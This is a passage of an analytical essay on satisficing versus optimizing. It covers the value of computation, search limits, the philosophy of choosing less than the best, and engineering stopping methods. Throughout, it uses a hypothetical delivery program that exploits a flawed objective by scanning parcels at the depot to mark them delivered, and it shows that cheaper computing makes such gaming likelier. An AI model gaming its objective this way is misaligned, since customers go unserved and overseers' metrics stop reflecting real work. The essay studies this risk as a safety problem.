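Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors do not treat her at once, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is not in respiratory failure, the ventilator may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts. Exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, so the program produces a rough probability first and refines it while the patient waits.

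To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that leaving respiratory failure untreated does 100 units of harm and that needless ventilation does 50. The program should then recommend the ventilator if the probability of failure is above one third. Its present estimate is 40%, and the finished calculation is equally likely to give 20% or 60%. If the program acts now, it recommends the ventilator, with an expected harm of 30. If it finished first, it would recommend the ventilator at 60% but not at 20%, and the expected harm would be 20 in either case. Finishing would therefore reduce the expected harm by 10 units, so the program should act at once if the delay would do more harm than that.

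Horvitz and colleagues call the value of finishing a calculation instantly the expected value of perfect computation. This value is zero if the finished calculation could only give 50% or 70%, because the program would recommend the ventilator in both cases. It then has no reason to continue, even if computing is free and takes no time. This reason to stop remains when computing is abundant, but it provides no restraint, because the agent still takes the option it rates highest.

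Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied the value of computation in game-playing programs. One simplification they used was to compare acting now with acting after one more step of reasoning. This comparison gives the right answer for independent offers at a fixed price, and the derivation of R above used it. But it can mislead an anytime planner, whose best plan improves in jumps. One more step of search will probably not improve on a 38-minute route, so a planner that looks only one step ahead may stop there, even if a thousand more steps would find the 31-minute route and be well worth the extra computation.

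*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms. These systems are used where the optimal answer is either impractical to compute or not worth the computation. As computing gets cheaper, more optimal answers become worth computing. The number of impractical ones that become practical depends on how fast the search grows with the size of the problem.

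### Problems where the gap stays open

In the stopping problem, every look has the same chance of finding something good. A planner that builds plans one action at a time does not have this advantage. With ten choices at each step, it has ten possible plans of one step, a hundred of two steps and a million of six. A blind search, which tries every sequence, needs ten times as much computation for each further step. If the price of computing halved every year, a planner that could search 12 steps ahead on a fixed budget would reach only 15 steps after a decade.

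Practical planners use heuristics to avoid most of these sequences. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger tested whether a good enough heuristic would remove the problem. They assumed a nearly perfect heuristic, one that never underestimates the remaining distance by more than a few steps, and counted the states that A* must still expand before it can rule out a shorter plan.

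In Gripper, one of the test problems, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps and there are about 10 million reachable states. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by one step, A* must expand 5,046,269 of them. If it underestimates by three steps, A* must expand nearly all of them, so the heuristic is practically useless. Going from 14 balls to 16 multiplies the work by about five.

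A* expands so many states because the robot can carry the balls in any order. Almost every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some shortest plan, so A* cannot rule it out even with a nearly perfect estimate. Other problems have the same difficulty for different reasons. When the task is to move one block from the top of a tower to the bottom, and the heuristic underestimates the distance to the goal by one step, A* must expand 914 states for 8 blocks and more than 103 million for 15.

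These counts apply to A* and other algorithms that rely only on expanding states and admissible heuristics. A planner that recognises the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper tasks of any size in polynomial time. More computing would not have replaced that insight. Two leading optimal planners of the time solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable limits, whereas satisficing planners solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

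According to *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, the main difficulty of optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, not finding the optimal plan. This limits what the result can show about behaviour. A robot that has the 47-step plan moves the balls in the same way whether or not it can prove that the plan is the shortest. Most of the exponential computation goes into the proof, and an agent can act like a maximizer without it.

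The quality of the plans an agent gives up also matters. In *On the Value of Good Advice*, Dinh, Russell and Su (2007) studied heuristics that are accurate to within a small factor, and proved upper limits on the work of A* that depend only on how the values of the solutions are distributed. If many solutions are nearly as good as the best, A* may have a lot to rule out, but an agent that settles for one of them loses very little. Establishing the exact optimum can therefore still take too much computing when the improvement would be too small to matter.

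### How guidance closes it sooner

Forecasts based on raw computing power leave out changes in the search method. A planner that can examine 10¹² sequences can search 12 steps ahead when each step has ten choices. If something narrows those ten choices to the two most promising, the planner can search almost 40 steps ahead with the same number of sequences. Even if evaluating each step then takes a thousand times as much computing, it still reaches about 30 steps. Each further tenfold increase in computing adds more than three steps instead of one.

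People can write such guidance by hand. Rolling Stone, a program for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, solved 5 of 90 standard puzzles with a basic heuristic search, and 57 after its developers added search techniques, many of them specific to the game. A program can also learn guidance from examples. Best-of-n with a language model works only because training has already made most strings of words very unlikely. A hundred sampled responses to a question will usually include several sensible ones, while a hundred random strings of words would include none.

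The stopping problem can be used to compare learning with cheaper computing. An agent that needs an option of a certain quality has to examine 1/p options on average, where p is the share that are good enough. If training raises that share from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average search falls from a million options to a hundred. Without the training, the price of examining an option would have to fall ten-thousandfold to save as much, which would take about thirteen years if it halved every year.

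Learned guidance helps an agent find good plans sooner than it helps the agent prove that a plan is the best. If the guidance excludes the best plan, searching the remaining choices won't find it, and the agent may never learn that it existed. An agent trained on ordinary delivery days may also narrow the choices badly when a bridge closes. So learned guidance can make satisficing unnecessary for familiar tasks while unfamiliar ones still require more computing than the agent has.

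The amount of computing that would make satisficing for tractability unnecessary depends on the problem. Computers can already find the best plan for one van delivering one parcel. For two hundred deliveries, a guided planner might soon produce schedules that nobody can improve on, but proving them optimal could remain infeasible indefinitely.

### When the harmful plan is easy to find

Limits on computing may not protect against a flawed objective. They keep an agent from pushing its objective to the extreme on problems where it cannot find the best plan. But the gap between the best plan and the one the agent finds is widest on hard problems, and a plan that exploits a flawed objective may be easy to find.

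In the parcel example, suppose again that one candidate plan in a thousand uses the scanning trick, which scores a perfect 1. The other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program has data on how often each score occurs, but not on which plans use the trick. It sets the best threshold given the computing needed to evaluate each plan, then takes the first plan that reaches that threshold.

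| Price of a look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Chance that the program accepts the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.000002 | 0.999 | about 450 | 45% |
| 0.00000002 | 0.99998 | about 980 | 98% |

The program follows the same stopping rule in every row. At the highest price, it almost always delivers the parcels, because it stops before it finds the trick. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it disappears as computing gets cheaper.

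Even expensive computing offers little protection if the trick is easier to find. When one candidate in five uses the trick, the program accepts it about 75% of the time, even at a price of 0.02. Guidance that a program learns from its scores could make the trick easier to find, because it steers the search toward whatever has scored well before.

The difficulty of proving a plan optimal doesn't help here either. The Gripper robot needs an enormous search to prove that no plan is shorter than 47 steps, but no search is needed to prove that a plan scoring 1 is optimal when the scale ends at 1. The trick may also be short. With ten choices per step, a blind search can find a five-action trick among 100,000 sequences, while an honest round of forty actions is one of 10⁴⁰. So a program far too weak to find the best schedule for two hundred deliveries can still find the plan in which nobody delivers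 anything. Limited search does delay some harmful plans, because they are hard to find.

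## Is it rational to refuse a better option that costs nothing to find?

When looking further takes no effort, saving effort can't justify stopping. Since the 1980s, moral philosophers have argued over whether someone who knows every option, and can have any of them, could still have a good reason to choose less than the best.

### The afternoon snack and the fairy-tale wish

It is mid-afternoon and you have had a good lunch, so you are neither hungry nor full. There is a fridge of free snacks beside your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) argues that you can reasonably leave the fridge shut, even if you are not dieting, busy or saving your appetite for dinner. You may be content as you are and feel no need for a snack.

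This goes beyond Simon's account. Slote points out that economists had described people and firms that do not look for the best option, but not ones that turn it down. He quotes Simon's statement that a firm with several known options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of them. If such a firm knew all its options, it would make the same choice as a maximizer. The office worker already knows about the snack, so more knowledge would not change the decision.

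A sceptic could deny that going without a snack is any loss, since the pleasure is so small. Slote therefore turns to fairy tales in which the hero, granted a single wish, asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero could ask for more, would be better off with more, and may know this. Fairy tales often teach lessons about human folly, but they do not generally treat such a wish as foolish. Some heroes may ask for little because they fear offending whoever grants the wish, or fear that riches would corrupt them, and Slote agrees that these heroes are seeking what is best for themselves. But he sees no reason to assume that every modest wish has such a motive.

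He also adapts the case of the house seller, in which a buyer makes a firm offer and expects no answer for several days, believing that the seller is out of town. The seller could wait for a higher offer at no risk but accepts at once because the price is good enough. Slote defends this seller, but not someone who takes the lower of two firm offers, $80,000 and $90,000. He says that striving for a higher price might be "grubbing" but accepting one already offered is not, and that people can rarely be sure they will never need another $10,000. The hero of the fairy tale can be sure, because the wish guarantees a comfortable life.

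In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2004) later named the two sides of this dispute. On the instrumental conception, seeking less than the best is rational only when maximizing is impossible or when settling for less in one matter helps achieve the best result overall. On the non-instrumental conception, which he called "decidedly the minority view", satisficing is sometimes rational in itself. Free search removes the most common instrumental reason, because someone who settles for a decent house to have more time with the children saves no time if looking takes none. The non-instrumental view doesn't depend on saving time, but its defenders have to explain why settling is rational.

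### Can "good enough" be a reason to refuse something better?

Philip Pettit raised the main objection in 1984, in reply to an earlier paper by Slote. He argued that a person who chooses moderate wealth has a reason to choose it, because it is good enough, but has no reason to choose it *over* great wealth, and that this makes the choice irrational.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, makes the same point with a seller who receives two simultaneous offers for a house, $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to take it. Schmidtz does not define rationality, but he proposes that a choice is rational only if the chooser did not recognise clearly better reasons for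 an option they passed over.

One of Slote's answers is that people do not always need a reason to choose one option over another. He recalls reading that the British statesman Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left staircase to a party rather than the right. But this answer only covers ties, and the two options Pettit's chooser faces are not tied. Schmidtz considers a commuter who grabs the first blouse in her closet because she is late for a train. She can rationally choose on impulse, since comparing blouses would waste time. She would lose that justification if comparing them took no time and one blouse were clearly better.

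Slote's other answer is more promising. He says a moderate person has a reason to turn down great wealth just because it is far more than they need. To show that lack of need can be a reason, he gives the example of people offered one or two free copies of the morning paper. Many would take one because they don't need a second, even if they weren't worried about carrying two or leaving too few for others.

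A critic could reply that lack of need only breaks ties, because the second newspaper would leave its owner no better off. Slote thinks it implausible that a consideration should have force of its own but never enough to outweigh even a small gain. He compares the critic's position to that of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who let equality decide only between actions with equally good consequences. The newspaper example shows that lack of need can count for something, but the argument about how much it counts against a real gain still rests on whether we find the office worker and the hero reasonable.

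The office worker can also refuse because their present state is already satisfactory. To isolate this reason, Slote imagines a hotel guest who is reading a free newspaper when a nervous new employee offers to swap it for an identical copy. Lack of need can't explain a refusal, since the guest wants a newspaper, but the guest can sensibly say that the present copy is fine. This reason can't support the fairy-tale wish, because a poor hero who asks for moderate wealth wants their present state to change.

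Another objection is that knowingly choosing what one judges to be worse is weakness of will. Slote replies that people who object this way confuse the result of a choice with the choice itself. Someone who gives up their own comfort to help others gets a worse result for themselves, but may still believe that they did the best thing they could. The hero can likewise admit that moderate wealth leaves them less well off without admitting that they should have asked for more.

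### Choosing while options are still arriving

Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes most sense as a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer at a cafeteria counter may take the first meal that is balanced and reasonably tasty, while an optimizer keeps looking until the counter ends or time runs out. But when all the meals are side by side and already ranked, Schmidtz finds it "hard to see the point" of taking a lower-ranked one.

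An optimizer can also stop early, by working out when another look is no longer worth the effort. Schmidtz insists that a satisficer is doing something different, even if both stop at the same point. The optimizer needs to know the odds of finding something better, and for a tube of toothpaste those odds may not be worth learning. A satisficer only has to recognise an acceptable tube. Satisficing therefore requires less information as well as less effort, though the information advantage also disappears when the person already knows every option.

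He suspects that ordinary experience explains why we sympathise with the seller who accepts the first good offer. In a real housing market, a seller who turns down a good offer risks not getting another as good. Slote stipulates that his seller runs no such risk, but people may still judge the case by instincts formed in risky markets.

Switching to a better option can take effort even when finding it takes none. Suppose a person learned of a slightly better house every month. Moving to each one would mean packing every month and never enjoying a home long enough to justify the trouble. Schmidtz says people need to be content with what they have for a while to benefit from changes they have already made. This person has good reason to refuse better houses because staying put makes life as a whole go better. In Schmidtz's view, satisficing is only ever justified as a means to an end like this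 one.

Moderation is separate from satisficing because it concerns how much a person wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by the age of thirty is a satisficer with immoderate wants. An optimizer may have modest wants, if a small amount of money would fully satisfy them. Slote had treated moderation and satisficing together. Schmidtz discusses Slote's example of a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer, like her mother, but not the best she could be. She may want time for other things, or find her mother's example easier to follow than a vague ideal of perfection. She could also conceivably value moderation for its own sake.

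A person with that last preference has a reason to choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options. Free search does not weaken that reason, because learning about a grander option does not make the person want it. But this person is choosing the option they prefer overall, so Pettit's objection does not apply.

### Are apparent satisficers really optimizing?

Goh argues in *We Are Optimizers* that every convincing case of satisficing is a case of optimizing. The argument starts from a "Perfect Sale" in which a seller, Moe, has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows them all, every buyer will wait, and he cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. If Moe rejects the third offer and takes the fourth, his only reason can be that the fourth is more money, which is also a reason to take the fifth.

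Moe could prefer the fourth offer because its buyer is a friend, but then he would not be choosing it for its price. He could also say, as Slote does of the moderate person, that reasons depend on the chooser's outlook. Goh replies that if whatever a person finds reasonable is reasonable, then no choice is irrational, not even that of someone who is going blind from overwork and still insists on making as much money as possible. Slote and Goh may not disagree much about the Perfect Sale itself, given what Slote says about the seller with two firm offers.

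A harder case comes from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who describes being on the Italian Riviera when someone offered her a stay in Rome. She would have been happier in Rome, even allowing for the hassle, but was content to stay. Goh assigns numbers to the case. With seven days left, staying is worth 10 units a day, or 70 in all. Travelling to Rome takes one day and subtracts 2 units for hassle, and the remaining six days are worth 12 each, which also makes 70. On these figures she gives up nothing by staying. But if the hassle were only 1 unit, Rome would come out ahead and staying would be a sacrifice. Goh therefore shows that someone *could* be optimizing when they stay on the Riviera, but not that Greenspan was.

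The general argument in *We Are Optimizers* is a dilemma. Refusing the best option without a reason isn't rational. If someone does have a reason, such as contentment or moderation, it must be worth enough to make up for what they gave up, so the option they took was at least as good all along.

Slote had already answered an argument of this kind by comparing it to the claim that all human behaviour is selfish. Someone who dies to save others does what they most want to do, but it would be absurd to conclude that they were pursuing their own greatest good. Goh assumes that every reason for choosing an option must also count toward how good the option is, and Slote denies this. Their disagreement does not affect what the hero of the fairy tale wishes for, or how effortless search would affect the wish. Both also accept that refusing the better option requires some reason other than the trouble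 of finding it.

### Reasons that compete with getting the most

Tucker (2017), in *How to Think About Satisficing*, distinguishes two ways of knowingly taking less than the best. In what he calls motivated submaximization, people aim to get as much of a good as they can but accept less because of a countervailing consideration, a reason independent of that good. Radical satisficers aim only at getting enough, purely for its own sake, and take an option because it gives them enough. Tucker considers only situations in which people know all their options and how they rank, so ignorance can't excuse their choice.

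Respect for rights is a familiar reason to refuse the best option. A person who wants to do as much good as possible may still refuse the option that would do the most, because it involves torturing someone. Family is another reason, as when a parent chooses what helps their own children most over something that would do more good overall. Both reasons hold however much computing power is available. Neither reason makes people content with less in general, since the first person will still do as much good as they can without torture.

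Tucker places Slote near this group. He reads Slote as saying that a moderate person always has some reason to take the best option, and will take it unless something such as lack of need counts against it. Van Roojen (2004) similarly concludes in *The Plausibility of Satisficing and the Role of Good in Ordinary Thought* that satisficing without thereby maximizing is rational, provided that some reasons for action are not about maximizing value of any kind. A person who accepted only maximizing reasons would have no reason to refuse a better option that took no effort to find.

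### When nothing counts as the best

People may also be unable to say which option is best because the goods involved have no common measure. Goh discusses Henry Richardson's example of an engineer choosing a road surface. Porous asphalt drains best, hot-rolled asphalt is easiest to lay, and concrete lasts longest. Like Simon's job-seeker, the engineer would not know how to trade one quality against another even with complete information about each option.

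Richardson (2004), in *Satisficing*, agrees that such trade-offs usually prevent people from optimizing, but calls this a "relatively banal insight". He argues that philosophers run into problems when they turn satisficing into a rival decision method. Such a method needs a measure of what is good enough, and supplying one pushes its defenders toward a highly idealized account of a person's preferences. That would be an awkward result for a method that Simon introduced because people lack complete and consistent preferences.

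Goh thinks the engineer can still optimize by deciding how much each quality matters in this case, as the table shows.

| Material | Durability (weight 0.7) | Drainage (weight 0.2) | Ease of laying (weight 0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Hot-rolled asphalt | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Porous asphalt | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Concrete scores highest with these weights. Suppose the engineer has no confidence in any set of weights and instead requires at least 0.6 on every quality. Only hot-rolled asphalt passes. Without weights, no material is better overall, so the engineer has not refused a better option. This kind of satisficing remains useful when search takes no effort, though someone still has to justify the minimums.

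In other cases, for every option there is a better one. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine". The wine keeps improving, so whatever day the immortal drinks it, waiting one more day would have been better. Knowing the quality of the wine on every future day would not help, because no day is best. In Tucker's version, a genie will grant any level of well-being, with no maximum.

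Roy Sorensen concludes that any choice in such a situation is irrational. Many other philosophers think it is rational to choose some arbitrarily high level. Schmidtz supports them by pointing out that the immortal could also never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on some day. The immortal might decide to drink it within the year and then pick New Year's Eve.

Goh argues that stopping still counts as optimizing, because when no stopping point is best, stopping anywhere is optimal. This is a very loose use of "optimal", since drinking the wine tomorrow would be as optimal as waiting a century for far better wine. The case shows that a person with unlimited knowledge may have to settle for less than they could get. But it gives no reason to settle for a modest amount, because an immortal who waits a million years before drinking also settles for less than they could get.

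### May a person stop for no other reason than having enough?

Radical satisficing cannot appeal to any of these reasons. Suppose someone can have a life containing 9,000,001 units of well-being but chooses one containing 9,000,000, even though there is no reason against choosing the larger amount. Ben Bradley objects that choosing less in this way is completely gratuitous.

Tucker defends the choice by arguing that a reason can justify an option without requiring it. A reason that justifies an option makes it acceptable to choose, while one that requires it makes it unacceptable not to choose it unless other reasons intervene. He suggests that the extra benefit of a better option justifies choosing it either way, but requires choosing it only when the alternative is not good enough. A destitute person would then need some competing reason to turn down a decent income, while someone whose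 life is already going very well could accept or decline another unit. The 9,000,000 units are also a reason to choose the smaller option, so on this account the choice is made for a reason.

The proposal is coherent, and it shows that Pettit's objection assumes that when there is any reason to prefer the better option, one needs a competing reason to refuse it. Supporters of the objection have seldom defended this assumption. But the proposal's coherence does not show that it is correct, and Tucker calls the result a stalemate because he finds no good argument that radical satisficing is ever appropriate and none that it never is.

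The problem is more serious in morality, because the person who loses out may be somebody else. Satisficing consequentialism holds that an action is right if its consequences are good enough. Slater explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that many philosophers reject this theory because it permits people to do less good for no reason. Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair it by applying "good enough" to the effort a person makes. On his version, a situation can demand only a limited amount of willpower, and people must do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making.

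Suppose a volunteer gives one Saturday to a food bank, and morality demands no more. Two shifts are equally tiring, but one feeds forty people and the other feeds sixty. Chappell's rule allows the volunteer to stay at home the following Saturday but not to choose the shift that feeds forty. "Good enough" applies to how much effort the volunteer makes, and they must do the best they can within that limit. If finding the better shift took no effort, both shifts would still be just as tiring, so the limit would remain, but the volunteer would have no excuse for missing the better shift. Slater argues that the repaired theory still fails.

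Free search therefore removes only the reasons for stopping that depend on the trouble of looking or the lack of information. A person may still stop because they want only a moderate amount, because changing course has drawbacks, or because getting more would violate someone's rights or demand too much effort. They may also have to stop because their options have no common measure or no upper limit. Justifying stopping merely because an option is good enough takes something like Tucker's account of reasons, on which stopping is permitted but not required. The person who takes all 9,000,001 units does nothing wrong, and Slote likewise allows that maximizing need not be irrational. A person *ought* to stop at enough only if they have a further reason, such as a duty to someone else.

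## Which engineering methods stop short of the best even when computing is free?

People turn down better options because they want only a moderate amount, or because taking more would wrong someone else. Designers have to build such reasons into a machine. Engineers have several methods for making a program stop at a good enough result, and some would work the same way on an infinitely fast computer. The methods differ in what they limit, and a program that accepts a modest result on one measure may still maximize or minimize another.

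### Leaving a search setting alone

Weighted A* with its weight fixed at 2 stops at a plan that takes at most twice as long as the shortest one, however fast the computer is. A designer can also make the search stop at the first plan it finds that would take 60 minutes or less to carry out.

Both settings still work when computing is free, but nothing in the program prevents someone from changing them. Resetting the weight from 2 to 1 takes a moment, and the delivery firm would then get shorter routes without paying more. The settings also limit only how bad a plan can be, so the search will return the best plan if that is the first one it finds that qualifies.

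A fixed weight can rule out every plan that does the intended task when the objective is flawed. Suppose the program minimises the time until a parcel's status is "delivered", and a driver can trigger that status in 2 minutes by scanning the parcel at the depot. A search with w = 2 and an admissible heuristic must then return a plan that takes at most 4 minutes, twice the fastest time, but a real delivery takes at least 31. (If the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the customer, it overestimates the time remaining before the depot scan, and the guarantee no longer holds.) A fixed limit of 60 minutes does not depend on the fastest plan, so it allows a real delivery that takes 38 minutes. It also allows the depot scan, and the search returns whichever plan it reaches first.

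### Thresholds in games against an opponent

Some planners have to guarantee a result even if traffic, weather or a rival behaves as badly as possible. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) models this as a game in which two players move a token between states and every move has a cost. One player tries to keep the total cost low and the other to raise it. Later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 2, each move's cost is given half the weight of the previous move's, so a robot that uses 3 units of charge on every move has a total of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6.

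An optimizer calculates the lowest total that the robot can guarantee. Bansal and colleagues ask instead whether the robot can guarantee a total within some threshold, such as the capacity of its battery. The standard optimizing method, value iteration, works out the best result for a game of one move, then two moves, and so on. For a game with V states and E transitions, it needs about V rounds and examines every transition in each, so it takes about V × E steps even if arithmetic is instantaneous. Stopping once the threshold question is settled doesn't help in the worst case, because the threshold may be very close to the optimum.

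The faster method uses an automaton, a simple machine that reads the costs one at a time and stores only how the running total compares with the threshold. Suppose every cost is a whole number from −5 to 5, where negative costs stand for recharging, and the total must not exceed 3. With a discount factor of 2, each move counts half as much as the one before, so two opening costs of 5 give a running total of 7.5. Recharging fully on every later move would recover only 2.5, so the automaton can already record a failure. It can also record a success early if the total is low enough. When the discount factor is a whole number, only a limited number of cases lie in between, about ten in this example. The running time is then proportional to V + E, multiplied by factors for the largest cost and the written length of the threshold. On about 290 test games, the optimizing program solved only games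 with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton-based program solved some with more than 50,000.

That advantage only saves computation, so it gives no reason to satisfice once computing is free. Bansal and colleagues also claim that satisficing solutions have wider uses, because a designer can combine a cost threshold with a goal about the order of events, such as "eventually inspect the far bay". They cite earlier work proving that optimization cannot, in general, be combined with such goals.

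Suppose the inspection costs 8 units, waiting costs nothing and the discount factor is 2. Inspecting after k waits then costs 8/2ᵏ. One more wait always halves the cost, so no plan that includes the inspection is the cheapest, just as no day is best for drinking the ever-improving wine. A threshold of 1 solves this problem, because the robot can meet it by waiting three moves and then inspecting the bay. This reason for a threshold remains when computing is free. But waiting a million moves also meets the threshold, and the method does not favour the shorter wait.

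### Saving trials in the world

A van driver learns how long a route takes by driving it, and a faster computer does not shorten the drive. An agent facing a bandit problem likewise learns about its options by trying them, so it has a reason to satisfice even when computing is free. The number of trials needed to find an option within ε of the best, with a given confidence, grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the acceptable gap quadruples the trials.

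In the satisficing version that Reverdy and colleagues study, an option whose average reward m is below the threshold M counts as a loss of M − m, and any other option counts as no loss. They mention robots that adapt to damage, such as a failed motor, by trying new ways of moving. The robots' designers had them look for a way of moving that performed above a set level, because finding the best one would have taken longer.

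*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over a sequence of actions. The ordinary agent keeps a range of guesses about the long-run value of each action. At the start of each attempt, it picks one guess at random and acts as if that guess were true, so it keeps exploring until it has identified the best behaviour. The satisficing agent makes an extra calculation at every step to look for an action that is nearly as good as the best but requires little information about the true values to choose. The designers set the balance between closeness to the best and information required with a number β. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and when β is very high, it behaves like the ordinary agent.

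One test, ConfluenceSwim, has three rivers that meet where the agent starts. The agent earns a reward for swimming to the far end of a river, and the river with the strongest current offers the largest reward. With some values of β, the agent settled for a smaller reward on an easier river. With another value, it learned the optimal behaviour more efficiently than the ordinary agent. Arumugam and colleagues report that their agent needs more computation per step than the ordinary one, so satisficing here uses extra computing to reduce the experience an agent needs.

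The reason for stopping therefore remains when computing is free, unless someone has an accurate simulator of the rivers, in which case simulated trials would be free too. The method also doesn't make an agent refuse a better option it already knows about. The only thing that counts against the best action in the agent's calculation is the information needed to identify it. Once the agent knows which river yields the most, choosing it requires no further information, so the agent will prefer it at any β above zero.

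### Meeting a target when the data may be wrong

Planning from past records raises a different problem, which Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best in limited data is usually worse than it looks. Suppose three routes each take 35 minutes on average, but ten days of records show averages of 33, 35 and 37. An optimizer picks the first route and predicts 33 minutes, but drivers take 35 on average.

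In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) write that this problem concerns them more than tractability. A firm that plans one week at a time from a year of records has at most 52 examples, and more computing power can't add to them. They choose a target somewhat worse than the best result in the records, then look for the plan that best keeps to that target if the records are misleading.

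Let x be a plan, z the uncertain quantities, such as traffic delays, and f(x, z) the resulting cost. P̂ is the distribution of z in the records, P is any other distribution that might turn out to be the true one, and Δ(P, P̂) is the distance between the two. The target τ can't be lower than the best average cost in the records. The method then solves

κ = min k, subject to E_P[f(x, z)] − τ ≤ k·Δ(P, P̂) for every P,

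choosing both the plan x and a number k of at least 0. The left side of the constraint is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the target. The number k, called the fragility, limits this excess per unit of distance from the records. When P = P̂ the distance is zero, so the plan must meet the target if the future matches the records.

For example, suppose the traffic delay on the main roads, z, averages 10 minutes in the records and can't exceed 50. The motorway takes 21 + z minutes, a mixed route takes 30 + z/2, and the side streets always take 38, so their recorded averages are 31, 35 and 38 minutes. The distance between the records and another pattern of delays is the average number of minutes by which the recorded delays would have to shift to match it. The worst case is a delay of 50 minutes every day, at a distance of 40. The motorway would then take 71 minutes, which exceeds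 a target of 36 by 35, so its fragility is 35/40.

| Target (minutes) | Fragility of motorway | Fragility of mixed route | Fragility of side streets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.00 | misses target | misses target | motorway |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.48 | misses target | mixed route |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0 | side streets |

Comparing three routes takes almost no computing, so free computing would not change any of these choices. The mixed route is 4 minutes slower on an average day but gives better results on bad days. Long and colleagues tested the method on an investment portfolio and a supply network, and found that its plans did better on new data. The usual alternative, robust optimization, minimises the worst-case cost within a fixed distance of the records. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), the satisficing solutions in those tests dominated those from robust optimization.

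Adding data affects the method more than adding computing power does. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) analyse targets set at 1 + ε times the lowest average cost in the records. They prove that, as the records grow, the true expected cost of the chosen plan ends up between τ/(1 + ε) and τ, where τ is the target. With a target of 36 minutes and a best average of 31, the chosen plan may still average up to 5 minutes longer than the best one, however many records the program has. If the records are plentiful and the future resembles the past, the optimizer's curse fades, and the remaining reason to accept those extra minutes is that conditions may change.

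Researchers have since added guarantees and learning. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits the probability of missing the target by using records held back from planning. In each round, the learner in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) chooses the action with the lowest estimated fragility.

The method does not protect against a flawed objective, because it allows for errors in the distribution of z but takes the cost function f as correct. If f measures the time until a parcel's status is "delivered", scanning the parcel at the depot takes 2 minutes in any traffic, so this trick has a fragility of 0 at every target in the table. A program that minimises fragility would rank it above the motorway and the mixed route, and no lower than the side streets.

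### Optimizing as hard as possible inside limits

Engineers often set a minimum standard for one quantity and then optimize another without restraint. A delivery firm might require 95% of its parcels to arrive by noon while using as little fuel as possible. The requirement works as an aspiration level, and free computing doesn't remove it. But exceeding 95% doesn't improve the objective, so a powerful optimizer will stop there if greater punctuality uses any more fuel.

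The rule allows ten of 200 parcels to arrive late. A weak program delivers late to scattered addresses, while one with unlimited computing finds the ten parcels whose prompt delivery takes the most fuel, and these may go to the same remote villages every day. The firm probably meant to allow for occasional bad luck, but its rule also permits consistently late delivery to particular customers.

A safety margin has a similar weakness, because a margin that is ample when a slow planner examines a few plans can fail when a faster one examines many. Suppose parcels are due by noon, and the firm accepts only plans with an estimated arrival time of 11:45 or earlier. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Suppose also that many fuel-saving plans would actually arrive just after noon. Each of these passes the check only if its estimate is at least 15 minutes too early,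 which happens about once in 740 cases. If the program examines ten such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 1%. If it examines a thousand, the chance is 74%. Because a late plan that passes uses less fuel, the program then chooses it.

A resource budget is safer when something outside the program enforces it. A van with 20 litres of fuel can't use 30, whatever the program plans. A budget gives much less protection if the program can meet it by changing how it records fuel, and free computing makes such a loophole easier to find.

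### Can strong optimization be a restraint?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that strong optimization can itself limit what a system can do. A car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program couldn't plan routes, because that ability would use resources without improving the translations. The argument requires a task bounded in space, time and scope, and an objective that penalizes resource use and side effects on people. The system then gains nothing from distant effects, and stronger optimization removes more of whatever the task doesn't need.

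This argument can hold even when computing is free, according to Drexler, because developers can set the charge for computing to shape the system, whatever computing actually costs. Spare abilities would then still carry a charge. The thrifty agent in the parcel example would keep its 38-minute route on any computer, as long as its designers went on charging it for every calculation. Its stopping rule would serve as restraint, even though it would save the firm little money.

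The argument is convincing for narrow tasks but less so for broad ones. Optimization removes an ability only if the penalty for keeping it exceeds its benefit, and a system that performs thousands of different tasks may use nearly all its abilities. Penalties for using resources can also favour the wrong plan. Scanning every parcel at the depot uses no fuel and very little planning, so a higher penalty on either makes the trick more attractive. Only a penalty for harm to customers would discourage it, and that requires checking whether they received their parcels, which the scans were meant to do.

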